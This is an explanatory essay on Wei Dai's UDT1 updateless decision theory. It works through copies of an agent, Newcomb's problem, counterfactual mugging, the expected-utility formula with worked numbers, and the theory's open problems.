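# UDT1: updateless decisions made separately by each copy of an agent

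## Deciding when your copies are deciding too

UDT1 is the first version of updateless decision theory, a proposal about how an agent should choose when other running copies of it are choosing too. It first appeared in Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, posted on 13 August 2009 on LessWrong, the web forum that became the main home of this family of theories. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai followed it in February 2010 with a revision called UDT1.1. Decision theory is the study of what an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. In most textbook cases the agent decides once, in one place, but in Dai's cases copies of the agent decide separately.

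Suppose a program runs in two rooms at once, and the two copies can't communicate. Each copy must print "cooperate" or "defect". If both cooperate, each earns $1,000,000; if both defect, each earns $1,000. If only one defects, it earns $1,001,000 and the other earns nothing. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses these payoffs for a Prisoner's Dilemma between two people who know that they reason in exactly the same way.

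A deterministic program that starts from the same data in both rooms will print the same word in both. The only possible outcomes are therefore joint cooperation and joint defection, and joint cooperation pays a thousand times as much. The argument for defecting is that it adds $1,000 to this room's earnings whatever the program in the other room prints. People can agree on every fact of this case and still disagree about what the program should hold fixed while it compares its options.

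If a red card hangs in one room and a blue card in the other, and the program can see the card, the two copies receive different data and may print different words. An agent's *input* is everything it remembers and observes, written as one string. Its *output* is the string that encodes its decision. A *copy* of the agent is another running instance of the same decision program, whether its input is the same or different. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. McAllister (2011), in the short formal note *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes it as a function from the set of inputs to the set of outputs. Two cards and two words allow four policies: cooperate on both cards, defect on both, cooperate on red only, or cooperate on blue only. With *m* outputs and *n* inputs there are *mⁿ* policies, so two words and ten cards allow 1,024. When a copy prints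 "cooperate" in the red room, that fixes the policy's output for red but leaves its output for blue undetermined.

### Expected utility, and two ways to compute it

Utility is a number that stands for how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The standard advice is to pick the act with the highest expected utility.

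The probabilities are easy to get wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. She has forgotten that studying changes her chance of passing. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for her case. If she studies, she has a 90% chance of passing, and passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8, so the expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1. If she does not study, she has a 20% chance of passing, and passing is worth 5 and failing −2, so the expected utility is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, which is lower, and she should study.

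So the probability of an outcome has to depend on the act, and the two standard theories differ on how. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weighs each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so it counts everything the act is evidence for. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the act's effects and holds fixed whatever the act cannot influence. The two theories agree in the student's case, since studying is evidence of passing precisely because it helps the student pass.

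They give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor with an excellent record has already guessed which the agent will do, and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

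| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A causal decision theorist reasons that her act cannot change what the predictor did earlier. If *q* is her probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth 1,000,000*q* and taking both is worth 1,000,000*q* + 1,000, so she takes both whatever *q* is. An evidential decision theorist lets the probability of the million vary with her act. If she is 95% confident in the predictor, Schwarz computes that one box is worth 950,000 and two are worth 51,000. More generally, if the predictor's accuracy is *p*, one box is worth 1,000,000*p* and two are worth 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*, so one box is worth more if *p* is above 50.05%.

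Schwarz reports that after more than fifty years of debate, no consensus is in sight. One-boxers point out that they nearly always leave with a million dollars and two-boxers nearly always with a thousand, in a problem where money is the only goal. Two-boxers answer that business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket makes nobody rich. In their view, one-boxers were offered a full box and then left $1,000 behind. Schwarz adds a rather good argument for two-boxing. Suppose a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would earn more. She will signal "both" whether the box is full or empty, so the agent knows her advice without looking.

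### The copy inside the predictor

The two-boxers' case leans on the prediction being over and done with. It helps to ask how the predictor arrived at it. One way would be to run the agent's own decision program in advance, on the input that the agent will later receive, and see what it prints. Newcomb's problem then becomes the two-room case again, with one of the rooms inside the predictor. (The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the twin Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem have the same structure.)

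Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision program, S, with some input X, and to work out what follows if S returns one string on X rather than another. Most immediately, every program that calls S on X receives that string, wherever and whenever it runs. A body is in one place, and its movements affect only what happens later. Dai treats the agent as a program because a program may run in several places, some of them in the past. He also observes that a predictor need not run S itself, since it can use a different program that always returns the same answers.

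Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, so will the other, even though neither influences the other and their designs may have nothing in common. This kind of dependence between identical or similar computations with no causal link is called logical correlation. It is narrower than correlation in general. If both calculators happen to be pink, repainting one gives no information about the color of the other.

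The difference matters because ordinary correlations can mislead an evidential reasoner. Suppose, as tobacco companies once suggested, that smoking does not cause cancer and that a gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke. In Schwarz's toy version, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility whether or not she has cancer, and cancer subtracts 10. Her probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she does not. EDT gives smoking an expected utility of −7 and abstaining −2, so she abstains. She gives up a pleasure to avoid evidence that she has the gene, even though abstaining cannot change whether she has it. Some defenders of EDT dispute that it recommends abstaining. Still, there is a principled reason to treat this case differently from Newcomb's problem, because Newcomb's predictor models her reasoning and the gene does not.

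When the predictor contains a copy of the agent, it is also less clear who is deliberating. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) analyses a version in which the person making up her mind may be the real participant or the simulated one. "I take one box" could then mean that the real participant takes one box, or that the simulated participant does and so determines what the predictor expects. The simple dominance argument for taking two boxes applies only to the version without such a simulation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning among several agents, argues more generally that CDT is the right formalism for an agent outside the system it models, but that an agent that deliberates inside that system needs a different one.

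The predictor in the story is right only 95% or 99% of the time and may work from a rough sketch of the agent, so its prediction is less tightly linked to the agent's choice than two runs of one program are to each other. There is also a logical problem, because a deterministic program has only one possible output on a given input. Asking what would happen if it returned something else means asking about an impossibility, like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were 7000. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this the main drawback of their theory relative to CDT. Dai's theory needs such an account too.

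### Refusing a payment one would have promised

In Newcomb's problem the agent decides before she sees what is in the opaque box. A second story, from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), takes that ignorance away. Omega, a predictor of perfect honesty and skill, comes to the agent and reports that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, and on tails Omega asks for $100. Had it landed heads, Omega would have paid out $10,000, but only to an agent who would have handed over the $100 on tails. The agent had no warning of any of this, and she will never meet Omega again. Should she pay? (Dai tells the story with heads and tails exchanged, which changes nothing.)

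Before the toss, the arrangement looks very good because it offers an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $10,000. Any agent who heard of it in time would want to commit to paying. After the toss, she refuses under both EDT and CDT because she has *updated* on the result.

To update on an observation is to strike out every possibility that the observation excludes and rescale the probabilities of the rest until they sum to one. In symbols, the new probability of A after observing B is P(A and B) / P(B). Before the toss the agent gives heads and tails a half each, and both branches contribute to the expected utility of being someone who pays. When she learns that the coin fell tails, the probability of heads drops to zero and the $10,000 disappears from the sum. What remains is −$100 for paying and $0 for refusing. (This assumes that she is sure she is the person Omega has asked, and not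 a simulation inside Omega's forecast.)

Her new belief that the coin landed tails is correct. The problem, if it is one, comes from using that belief to evaluate a choice that also has effects in the heads branch. In that branch, Omega has to work out what she would do on tails, and it could do so by running her program on the input "tails". The heads branch, which she has ruled out, would then contain a copy of her with the same input she has now.

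This problem can also arise without a coin or Omega. In Parfit's hitchhiker, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver will take her to the city if she promises to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over, and the driver detects lies 99% of the time. Once in the city, an agent who follows EDT or CDT sees nothing more to gain by paying, so she keeps her money. She can foresee this in the desert, so she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver leaves her there.

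According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of CDT may grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to take one box, yet maintain that the act of taking one box is irrational. They could likewise say that it is rational to bind oneself in advance to pay Omega but irrational to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares disagree. They argue that if binding oneself is rational, then so is behaving as though one had, which also saves the cost of the contract. The dispute is over whether an act is rational because it comes from a rational disposition. Nesov leaves this open and ends by asking his readers whether paying counts as winning.

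A reader complicated this in the comments under his post by inventing "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Whether it is better to be a payer then depends on how likely each visitor is. With Nesov's sums, the payer does better on average as long as the chance of meeting No-mega is below about a third. An agent who judges her choices from before the observation must use the probabilities she held then.

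In Dai's proposal, the agent uses its input to find the places where its output makes a difference, but never to rule out possible worlds, which is why it is called "updateless." This is enough to make it pay Omega, because both places where its output matters involve the same input.

It is not yet enough for the rooms with the cards, where the program in the red room knows that a copy sees blue and that the earnings depend on both. A program using UDT1 would choose a word for red and predict the word for blue, like any other fact about the world. A program using UDT1.1 would choose a whole policy, with an entry for red and an entry for blue, and print the entry for the card in front of it. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer whole policies for their own theory, but they remark in a footnote that the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents. In those dilemmas an agent has copies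 with different inputs, and it is hard to avoid asking whether each copy should choose its own output or a single choice should fix the outputs of all.

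## The UDT1 algorithm

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai gives the program S access to its own source code and its input X, and asks how it should choose the string Y that it returns. "Run S" doesn't answer this, because the aim is to work out what S should be.

S compares candidate strings by their consequences, and Dai starts with consequences inside other programs. If a program calls S on X, anyone who knows the program's code can work out how the rest of its run would differ if S returned Y rather than some alternative. Dai calls these differences the computational consequences of Y. Logical consequences include these and also effects on programs that never call S but contain an equivalent of it. The match can be partial, as when a subroutine returns only the first bit of S's answer or agrees with S on only some inputs. A predictor that forecasts only whether the agent will pay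 could be such a partial match.

### World programs and utilities

Dai treats the physical universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine. The agent usually doesn't know which program its universe corresponds to, so S includes a list of candidates, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, called *world programs*. Running a world program produces an *execution history*, a full record of the run. The agent's utility function, U, takes a sequence of these histories, one for each world program, and returns a number.

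Dai defines U on sequences because an agent might care about how one world compares with another. It might want somebody to discover a cure in at least one of two worlds, for instance, and care much less about a second discovery. If the agent has no preferences of this kind, its utility splits into a sum:

U(E) = p₁u₁(E₁) + p₂u₂(E₂) + …

Here uᵢ is the utility of what happens in world *i*, and pᵢ is the weight of that world, which is used like an ordinary probability. Dai's worked examples have this form. The weights are part of U, which the programmer fixes when writing S and which does not depend on X.

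### The formula

Having the source code of a world program is not the same as knowing how it will run. S can't work out every consequence of its output, so Dai gives it a subroutine that somehow forms beliefs about them. He calls this the *mathematical intuition*, and McAllister writes it as a function M. The expected utility of returning Y on input X is then

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) × U(E), summed over every E.

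X is the agent's input, and Y is one of the outputs it could return. E is a sequence of execution histories ⟨E₁, E₂, …⟩, and the sum covers every sequence that could occur as far as the algorithm or its programmer knows. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs would run exactly as E records if the algorithm returned Y on X. For each X and Y, these probabilities add up to one. U(E) is the utility of E. S calculates the sum for each possible Y and returns the Y with the highest total.

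The choice of Y affects how likely each sequence of histories is, but not its utility. Dai writes Y as a subscript on the probability, which is easy to overlook. A reader asked under Dai's post how Y could change the sum, since both factors appeared to depend only on E.

The formula has no separate term for a copy that receives a different input, so M has to estimate what that copy returns.

McAllister adds in a footnote that M does not strictly need the full source code of the world programs, only enough information to give the probabilities, though he thinks Dai generally assumes M has the full code. Dai presents the search through all outputs as a simplification, and expects that a practical program would use a cleverer method to find the best one.

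### Counterfactual mugging in numbers

Dai's version of counterfactual mugging has two world programs, one for each side of the coin, each with a weight of one half. The agent starts with a balance of 100 in both. The heads program calls S on the input "heads" and subtracts 100 if S returns "give $100". The tails program calls Omega's prediction function rather than S itself. The function forecasts what S would return on "heads", and the program adds 10,000 if the forecast is "give $100". The agent's utility is its final balance.

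Only the balances matter here, so there are four sequences to consider. Let *a* be the probability that Omega forecasts payment if S pays, and *b* the probability that Omega forecasts payment if S refuses.

| Balance in heads world | Balance in tails world | Utility | Probability if S pays | Probability if S refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,100 | 5,050 | *a* | 0 |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 1 − *a* | 0 |
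| 100 | 10,100 | 5,100 | 0 | *b* |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 1 − *b* |

With a reliable predictor, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0. Paying is then worth 5,050 and refusing is worth 100, so S pays. The third row would be slightly better than the first, but it occurs only if S refuses when Omega has wrongly predicted that S would pay.

Dai requires only that paying make the favorable forecast more likely by "a sufficiently large margin". With his numbers, paying is worth 50 + 5,000*a* and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*b*, where *a* and *b* are the probabilities of the favorable forecast if S pays and if S refuses. Paying is therefore better whenever *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.01. A predictor that is right 51% of the time, whether S pays or refuses, is accurate enough.

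The calculation depends on M detecting the link between the prediction and what S does. To estimate *a* and *b*, S has to examine the prediction function's code, which Dai leaves out. If M treated the prediction as independent of what S does, *a* and *b* would be equal, and S would keep its $100.

### Where the updating went

An agent that updated on "heads" would consider only the heads world and compare 0 for paying with 100 for refusing. When Yudkowsky raised this difficulty in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai answered that the agent keeps using the original probabilities whatever input it sees, and credited Nesov with this solution.

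An agent like this can still, in effect, learn from experience, because most worlds drop out of its calculation. Suppose that U is a sum over worlds, and that the output on X makes no difference to what happens in some of them. Those worlds add the same amount to the expected utility of every Y, so S can ignore them without changing which Y ranks first. It doesn't have to set their probabilities to zero or rescale the others.

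For example, suppose the mugging has a third world, in which Omega never appears and the balance stays at 100. This world has a weight of 0.98, and heads and tails have 0.01 each. With a reliable predictor, paying is worth 0 + 101 + 98 = 199, and refusing is worth 1 + 1 + 98 = 100. The third world adds 98 to both totals, so without it they are 101 and 2, and paying still leads by 99. An agent that wanted the remaining probabilities to sum to one could divide both by 0.02 and recover the original 5,050 and 100, but it would make the same choice.

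An updating agent discards the worlds in which it would not have observed X, while UDT1 ignores the worlds that its output on X cannot affect. In ordinary life these are nearly always the same worlds, so the two agents behave alike. In the mugging, an updating agent that observes heads discards the tails world, because nobody observes heads there, but UDT1 considers that world because what happens in it depends on what S returns on "heads".

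The philosopher Gary Drescher commented in the thread that his book *Good and Real* contains a similar case, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see that the large box is empty. He argues that the agent should still leave the $1,000 behind. He too would use the original probabilities, in both everyday and strange decisions. He added that the choice is easier to justify if the coin toss is a quantum event and both results physically occur.

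Yudkowsky thought that Dai might have solved an open problem, but he also found a consequence that he called "a huge bullet to bite". Someone tosses a fair coin. On tails, one copy of the agent wakes up in a red room. On heads, one copy wakes up in a red room and a googolplex of others wake up in green ones. Under UDT1, an agent that sees red bets as though this were no evidence about the coin. Each world has a weight of one half and contains one call of S on the input "red", so a ticket that costs *c* and pays 1 on tails is worth ½(1 − *c*) − ½*c* = ½ − *c*, and S buys it only if it costs less than a half. If the agent instead reasoned as though it could have been any of the copies, seeing red would make it almost certain of tails, because on heads nearly every copy sees green.

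### Bayesian predictions from an updateless agent

Dai's second example shows that UDT1 can reproduce Bayesian reasoning where Bayesian reasoning works. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and the world program draws them one at a time without putting any back. Before each draw, it calls S on the list of colors so far, and S returns a probability *q* that the next ball is red. The program then adds log₂ *q* to the score if the ball is red and log₂(1 − *q*) if it is white, so a confident prediction lowers the score only slightly when it is right but a great deal when it is wrong. S's goal is to maximize the average score over all the orders in which the balls could come out.

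The best rule is to return the number of red balls left divided by the total left. In Dai's sample run, S predicts 0.5 for the first ball, which is red, and loses 1 point. It predicts 4/9 for the second, which is also red, and loses 1.17 points. It predicts 3/8 for the third, which is white, and loses 0.68. The last red ball comes out on the seventh draw, so S returns zero for the three remaining draws and loses nothing on them. The final score is −7.977.

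That number is log₂(1/252), where 252 is the number of color sequences that five red and five white balls can make. The rule gives each sequence the same probability, so every run ends with the same score. A program that returned 0.5 every time would score −10.

How does an agent that never updates arrive at 3/8 after seeing two red balls? Of the 252 sequences, 56 begin with two reds. The third ball is red in 21 of these and white in 35. In the other 196 sequences the program never calls S on this input, so they add a constant and S can ignore them. The score also adds up draw by draw, so what S returns on other inputs has no bearing on the best answer here. S is left to maximize

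(21 log₂ *q* + 35 log₂(1 − *q*)) / 252,

and the maximum is at *q* = 21/56 = 3/8. A Bayesian would first eliminate the 196 sequences and rescale the rest, which puts 56 in the denominator where UDT1 has 252. The best *q* is the same.

Dai also suggests a cruder method. S could repeatedly generate a random function from histories to predictions and work out its average score, until it finds a good function. This method already rates complete policies, as UDT1.1 does.

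The agreement in the urn case is an example of what economists call dynamic consistency, which means that after an observation, an agent still prefers to follow its best advance plan. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* describes dynamic consistency as the primary justification for Bayesian updating. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives expected utility and Bayesian updating from a common set of axioms and proves how they relate to dynamic consistency. The justification works when an act chosen after an observation matters only in worlds where the observation occurs, as in the urn case. The mugging doesn't meet this condition, and there an agent who updates will abandon the plan she would have made before the toss, while UDT1 sticks to it.

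An agent that expects to abandon its own plan has a reason to modify itself in advance. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the conditions under which agents keep their properties over time, and sketch results for several versions of updateless decision theory.

### Supposing an output instead of observing an act

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and UDT1 both sum utilities weighted by conditional probabilities, but they use different conditions. An EDT agent in the mugging uses P(E | I see heads and I pay). Nobody sees heads in the tails world, so this condition gives the tails world a probability of zero. UDT1 uses the probability of E supposing that S returns "give $100" on the input "heads". This supposition is about a program, so it is true or false in every world, even one where nobody runs the program on that input. The tails world is compatible with it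 and stays in the sum.

*The entangled dimensions of decision theory* distinguishes three meanings of "what would happen if I chose this?": what the agent should expect after learning that she chooses the act, what would change if something causally set the act, and what else would be different if her decision procedure produced that output. Two theories that agree about every cause and correlation in a case can still weigh the options differently because they use different meanings of the question.

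UDT1 considers what follows from the decision procedure's output, and it keeps the original weights on the worlds. Both are necessary for an agent to pay Omega. If an agent keeps both worlds at one half but considers only what its act causes, the forecast is the same whether it pays or refuses, so *a* equals *b* and refusing is ahead by 50. If the agent reasons about the output of its decision procedure but has eliminated the tails world, refusing is ahead by 100.

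### What Dai left open

"Mathematical intuition" is a name for something Dai did not know how to build. He admitted in the comments that his proposal had "huge gaps". He had little idea how to handle uncertainty about logic and mathematics systematically, and he was not sure that maximizing expected utility made sense there. In the post, he described expected utility as a placeholder.

Whatever M turns out to be, its task is difficult. It must give a full set of probabilities for every Y, including those that S will never return. It cannot do this simply by running the world programs, because they call S and S calls M, so the calculation would never end. It must also identify S, or something equivalent to S, inside code that may look quite different.

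To get around the last two problems, one reader proposed that the world program call an "oracle" wherever it depends on the agent's decision. The oracle is certain to return the agent's future output. The agent would substitute each of its options for the oracle's answer, run the world program, and pick the option that did best. This agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and avoids the endless loop. A reply in the thread pointed out that whoever marks where the program depends on the decision may have already solved most of the problem that the decision algorithm was supposed to solve. An AI that met Omega in real life would not have a program with those places marked. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can answer a nontrivial question about behavior correctly for every program. The AI would have to use methods that are sometimes wrong, so it would still need a way to handle mathematical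 uncertainty.

It is also unclear which beliefs the agent should refuse to update. Yudkowsky noted that Omega could use an unknown binary digit of pi in place of the coin. The agent's uncertainty about a coin is represented by the weights inside U, which no input can change. But M represents its uncertainty about a digit of pi, and S might be able to calculate that digit. If M takes the result into account, the branch with the prize has a probability of zero and S refuses to pay. To go on paying, S would have to use the probabilities it had before the calculation. According to *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, Dai's proposal does this, relying on the agent's earlier beliefs about logic as well as about the world. McAllister's formula doesn't settle which probabilities S should use, since it requires only that M return proper probabilities.

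Dai's other major open problem is how to translate preferences into a utility function on execution histories, and he offers no method for doing so. A person may want a sick friend to recover, but U takes the complete record of a program's run as its input, so someone has to specify which patterns in that record amount to the friend's recovery. If the translation is faithful, S will serve the person's preferences by maximizing U.

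Dai makes the task even larger by suggesting that S should by default care about all mathematical structures, since nobody can rule out the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that they all physically exist. A reader complained that it was too early for this when simple, finite, deterministic cases were still unsolved. Dai replied that he had wanted to show how much work was left, and asked for more simple cases to test the theory on.

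## How UDT1 treats another copy

If the program S is in two identical rooms, the world program contains the call S(X) twice, and one choice sets the word in both rooms. If a red card hangs in one room and a blue card in the other, the world program contains two different calls, S(red) and S(blue). The copy in the red room chooses what S(red) returns, but it has to predict what S(blue) returns.

### Copies with the same input

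Suppose the copies play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Copies with identical inputs choose the same action, so these are the only possible outcomes, and S cooperates whether it cares about the payoff in one room or in both.

S also does not need to work out which room it is in. Philosophers who write about duplicates disagree about how confident an agent should be that it is one copy and not another. UDT1 does not use that probability, because the supposition "S returns Y on X" covers every copy with that input.

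Copies that receive the same input X can't divide up a task. If two of them had to go through a narrow door one at a time, both would step forward or both would wait. Choosing a whole policy wouldn't help, since a policy assigns only one action to X.

Two copies can also easily end up with different inputs. Two identical robots in separate rooms would have different inputs as soon as one noticed a scratch on the wall. A predictor can give a simulation the same string that the agent will later receive, and an engineer can do the same with two copies of a program. Otherwise, a copy will nearly always have a different input, and S will have to predict what the copy does.

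### Predicting a copy with a different input

Call the other copy's input X′ and its output Y′. The value of returning Y on X is then

EU(Y) = Σ q(Y′ | Y) × u(Y, Y′), summed over every Y′.

Here q(Y′ | Y) is the probability that S(X′) is Y′, supposing that S(X) is Y, and u(Y, Y′) is the utility of the outcome when the copies return those two outputs. If chance also affects the outcome, u is the average utility. This is Dai's formula with the sequences of execution histories grouped by Y′, so q(Y′ | Y) is the sum of M(X, Y, E) over all sequences E in which S returns Y′ on X′.

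S maximizes only over its output Y. With ten cards and two words, the copy in the red room chooses between two outputs and needs a probability for each of the 2⁹ = 512 ways S might respond to the other nine cards.

AI researchers use "environment" for everything that an agent does not choose. In that sense, S(X′) is part of the environment of the copy that sees X, even though it is an output of the same program. It is easy to slide from "this copy doesn't choose it" to "it doesn't depend on what this copy chooses", but UDT1 makes no such assumption. The prediction may vary with Y in any way that the mathematical intuition, M, finds plausible. Writing C for cooperating and D for defecting, and naming this copy's output first, three patterns are worth comparing:

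| The prediction | Chance that the other copy cooperates if this one cooperates | Chance that it cooperates if this one defects | What S compares |
|---|---|---|---|
| follows Y | 1 | 0 | u(C, C) with u(D, D) |
| ignores Y | *r* | *r* | *r* u(C, C) + (1 − *r*) u(C, D) with *r* u(D, C) + (1 − *r*) u(D, D) |
| opposes Y | 0 | 1 | u(C, D) with u(D, C) |

A causal decision theorist is always in the middle row. Nothing she does in the red room can affect the blue room, so she uses the same value of *r* for both options. This holds whether she is very unsure what the other copy will do or nearly certain that it will do as she does.

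In a comment on LessWrong, Dai gave a reason why a prediction should sometimes follow Y even when the inputs differ. When S works out the consequences of an option, it should assume that this option has the higher expected utility, because otherwise S would not return it. A very similar agent about to make the same decision will presumably find the same option better. The card game fits this description because its payoffs don't depend on color. The problem in the blue room is the problem in the red room with the colors exchanged, so the same argument settles both.

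A case where S prints opposite words in the two rooms is harder to construct. Suppose S breaks ties by choosing whichever word comes first on a list, and the two rooms list the words in opposite orders. If S prints "cooperate" in the red room only because of a tie-break, it will print "defect" in the blue room.

LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes Dai's way of weighing consequences as closer to evidential than to causal decision theory. It suggests that he may have wanted cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma between players whose decisions are sufficiently correlated. It also quotes Nate Soares's recollection that Dai was holding out for a theory in which the agent conditions on its output while uncertain about logic. On that reading, q is an ordinary conditional probability, the chance that S returns both Y and Y′ divided by the chance that S returns Y. S must therefore be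 unsure of its own output, because if it were certain that it would cooperate, the calculation for defecting would divide by zero.

In his 2018 critique *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asked Yudkowsky and Soares a question that also applies to UDT1. Suppose their theory gives one output on problem P and another on problem P′. When an agent considers what would happen if the output on P were different, may it hold the output on P′ fixed? If not, he warned, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

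UDT1 has no rule that holds the other output fixed, and it has the consequence Schwarz describes. Suppose returning Y on X lowers the agent's utility by 1 but raises by 0.3 the probability that S(X′) will be an output worth 10. UDT1 returns Y, because the expected gain of 3 exceeds the loss of 1. This is sensible if one piece of reasoning produces both outputs, because a program that reasoned differently on X would have reasoned differently on X′ too. But if M treats a coincidence as a dependence, S is like the smoker who gives up a pleasure to avoid bad news.

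In another of Schwarz's examples, the other decision-maker is the agent's father. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced exactly the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the right choice under that theory were not to have children, the son would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. So under functional decision theory he should have children, while a man who follows causal decision theory has none and lives more happily.

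Under UDT1 the son's choice doesn't determine his father's, because X contains the son's own memories and his father had different ones, so the son has to estimate q. But if he thinks the two decisions come from the same reasoning, UDT1 gives him the advice that Schwarz finds absurd. A defender could answer that Schwarz compares only the sons who were born, though I suspect few readers will find that reply as convincing here as in Newcomb's problem.

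### The Prisoner's Dilemma with two cards

Now let the copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma with different cards in front of them:

| | Other copy cooperates | Other copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| This copy cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| This copy defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose S values the sum of the two payoffs. Cooperating is then better whatever the other copy does. It yields 6 rather than 5 if the other copy cooperates, and 5 rather than 2 if the other copy defects.

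That argument holds the other copy's output fixed, but its conclusion also holds for almost any dependence between the two copies' outputs. Let *a* be the probability that the other copy cooperates if this one does, and *b* the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. Cooperating is worth 5 + *a* and defecting is worth 2 + 3*b*. Cooperating is therefore better unless *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, when both options are worth 5, so an agent with these values can cooperate even if it is badly wrong about its copies.

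If each player counts only its own payoff, cooperating is worth 3*a* and defecting is worth 1 + 4*b*. A causal reasoner sets *a* equal to *b* and defects. If instead the other player matches this one with probability *p*, whichever word this one prints, cooperating is worth 3*p* and defecting is worth 5(1 − *p*) + *p* = 5 − 4*p*. Cooperating is then better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. At 90%, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. At 60%, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

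The threshold depends on the payoffs. It is only 50.05%, the same as in Newcomb's problem, when joint cooperation pays a million dollars and defecting alone pays an extra thousand.

There are thus two ways to get cooperation, and Schwarz prefers to change what the agent wants. In his version, a prisoner called Twinky and her clone each serve one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten years. He argues that silence becomes the dominant option once Twinky cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own. With his numbers, silence is better only if the clone also stays silent. If the clone confesses, the two sentences add up to ten years whatever Twinky does. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow causal decision theory and care about others.

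Causal decision theory also recommends cooperation between copies that value the sum of their payoffs, so this cooperation is no evidence for UDT1's way of predicting copies. The two theories recommend different actions only when each player cares about its own payoff, and exact copies running UDT1 can't have that kind of conflict.

### Why exact copies want the same thing

In McAllister's account, the utility function is part of a UDT1 algorithm's specification, so copying the program copies the utility function too. Both copies therefore assign the same utility to every outcome, which means they are playing a common-payoff game.

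If a programmer tried to make S selfish by having U count only the payoff in the red room, the copy in the blue room would have the same U and would also work for the red room's benefit. It would cooperate, since that gives the red room 3 instead of 0 if the red room's copy cooperates, and 5 instead of 1 if that copy defects. The copy in the red room could predict this, defect and collect 5, which both copies would regard as the best possible result.

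"My payoff" is a different kind of value. It is *indexical*, meaning that, like the word "I", it refers to a different person depending on who uses it. In September 2023, Dai put indexical values first in a list of problems that updateless decision theory had left unsolved. He wrote that the theory "solves" the problem by implicitly assuming that the agent has no indexical values. U takes whole histories as input, and a history doesn't mark which person in it is "me". Humans do seem to have such values, and Dai did not know what to do about that.

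He also wrote that year that, contrary to a common misreading, a UDT agent doesn't have to value all its copies equally. It can favor one over another, but that preference can't change with what the agent observes.

Dai's earlier post *Where do selfish values come from?* sets out three ways to build a selfish agent. The first makes the agent's utility depend on its own perceptions. The second gives it a fixed utility function containing a detailed description of itself. UDT allows this, but nobody is born with such a description in their brain. In the third, the agent starts out caring about everyone, and after each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

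Agents of the first and third kinds refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, and they have reason to rewrite themselves. In the comments, Dai gives an example without a predictor. An egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will then choose between 1 unit of pleasure for itself and 2 units for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that copy will choose the 2 units, since either copy could turn out to be her own future. But once the copy exists and has the choice, it takes the 1 unit. So if she could modify herself before the copying, she would stop being that kind of egoist.

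Dai rejects the suggestion that selfish people should simply use causal decision theory, because they would have an incentive to give up both the theory and their indexical values as soon as they could modify themselves. He is unsure what humans should conclude from this. *Where do selfish values come from?* considers freezing one's present selfish values, and also rewinding them to what they were before one's first observation, when one was not yet selfish.

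A critic suggested in 2023 that the dispute between updateless and causal theories is entirely about values, because the updateless side cares about all its copies and the causal side only about the copy it finds itself to be. Dai thought this explained much of why people find UDT counterintuitive, but he denied that the dispute was merely semantic. Another participant objected that a decision theory doesn't value anything, and that a prisoner who faces her twin may want only to go home early. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who gives the other's payoff no weight still does better by cooperating if *p* is above 5/7, which supports this objection. The critic's suggestion fits counterfactual mugging better, because there the agent who pays takes a loss to benefit a branch she knows she is not in.

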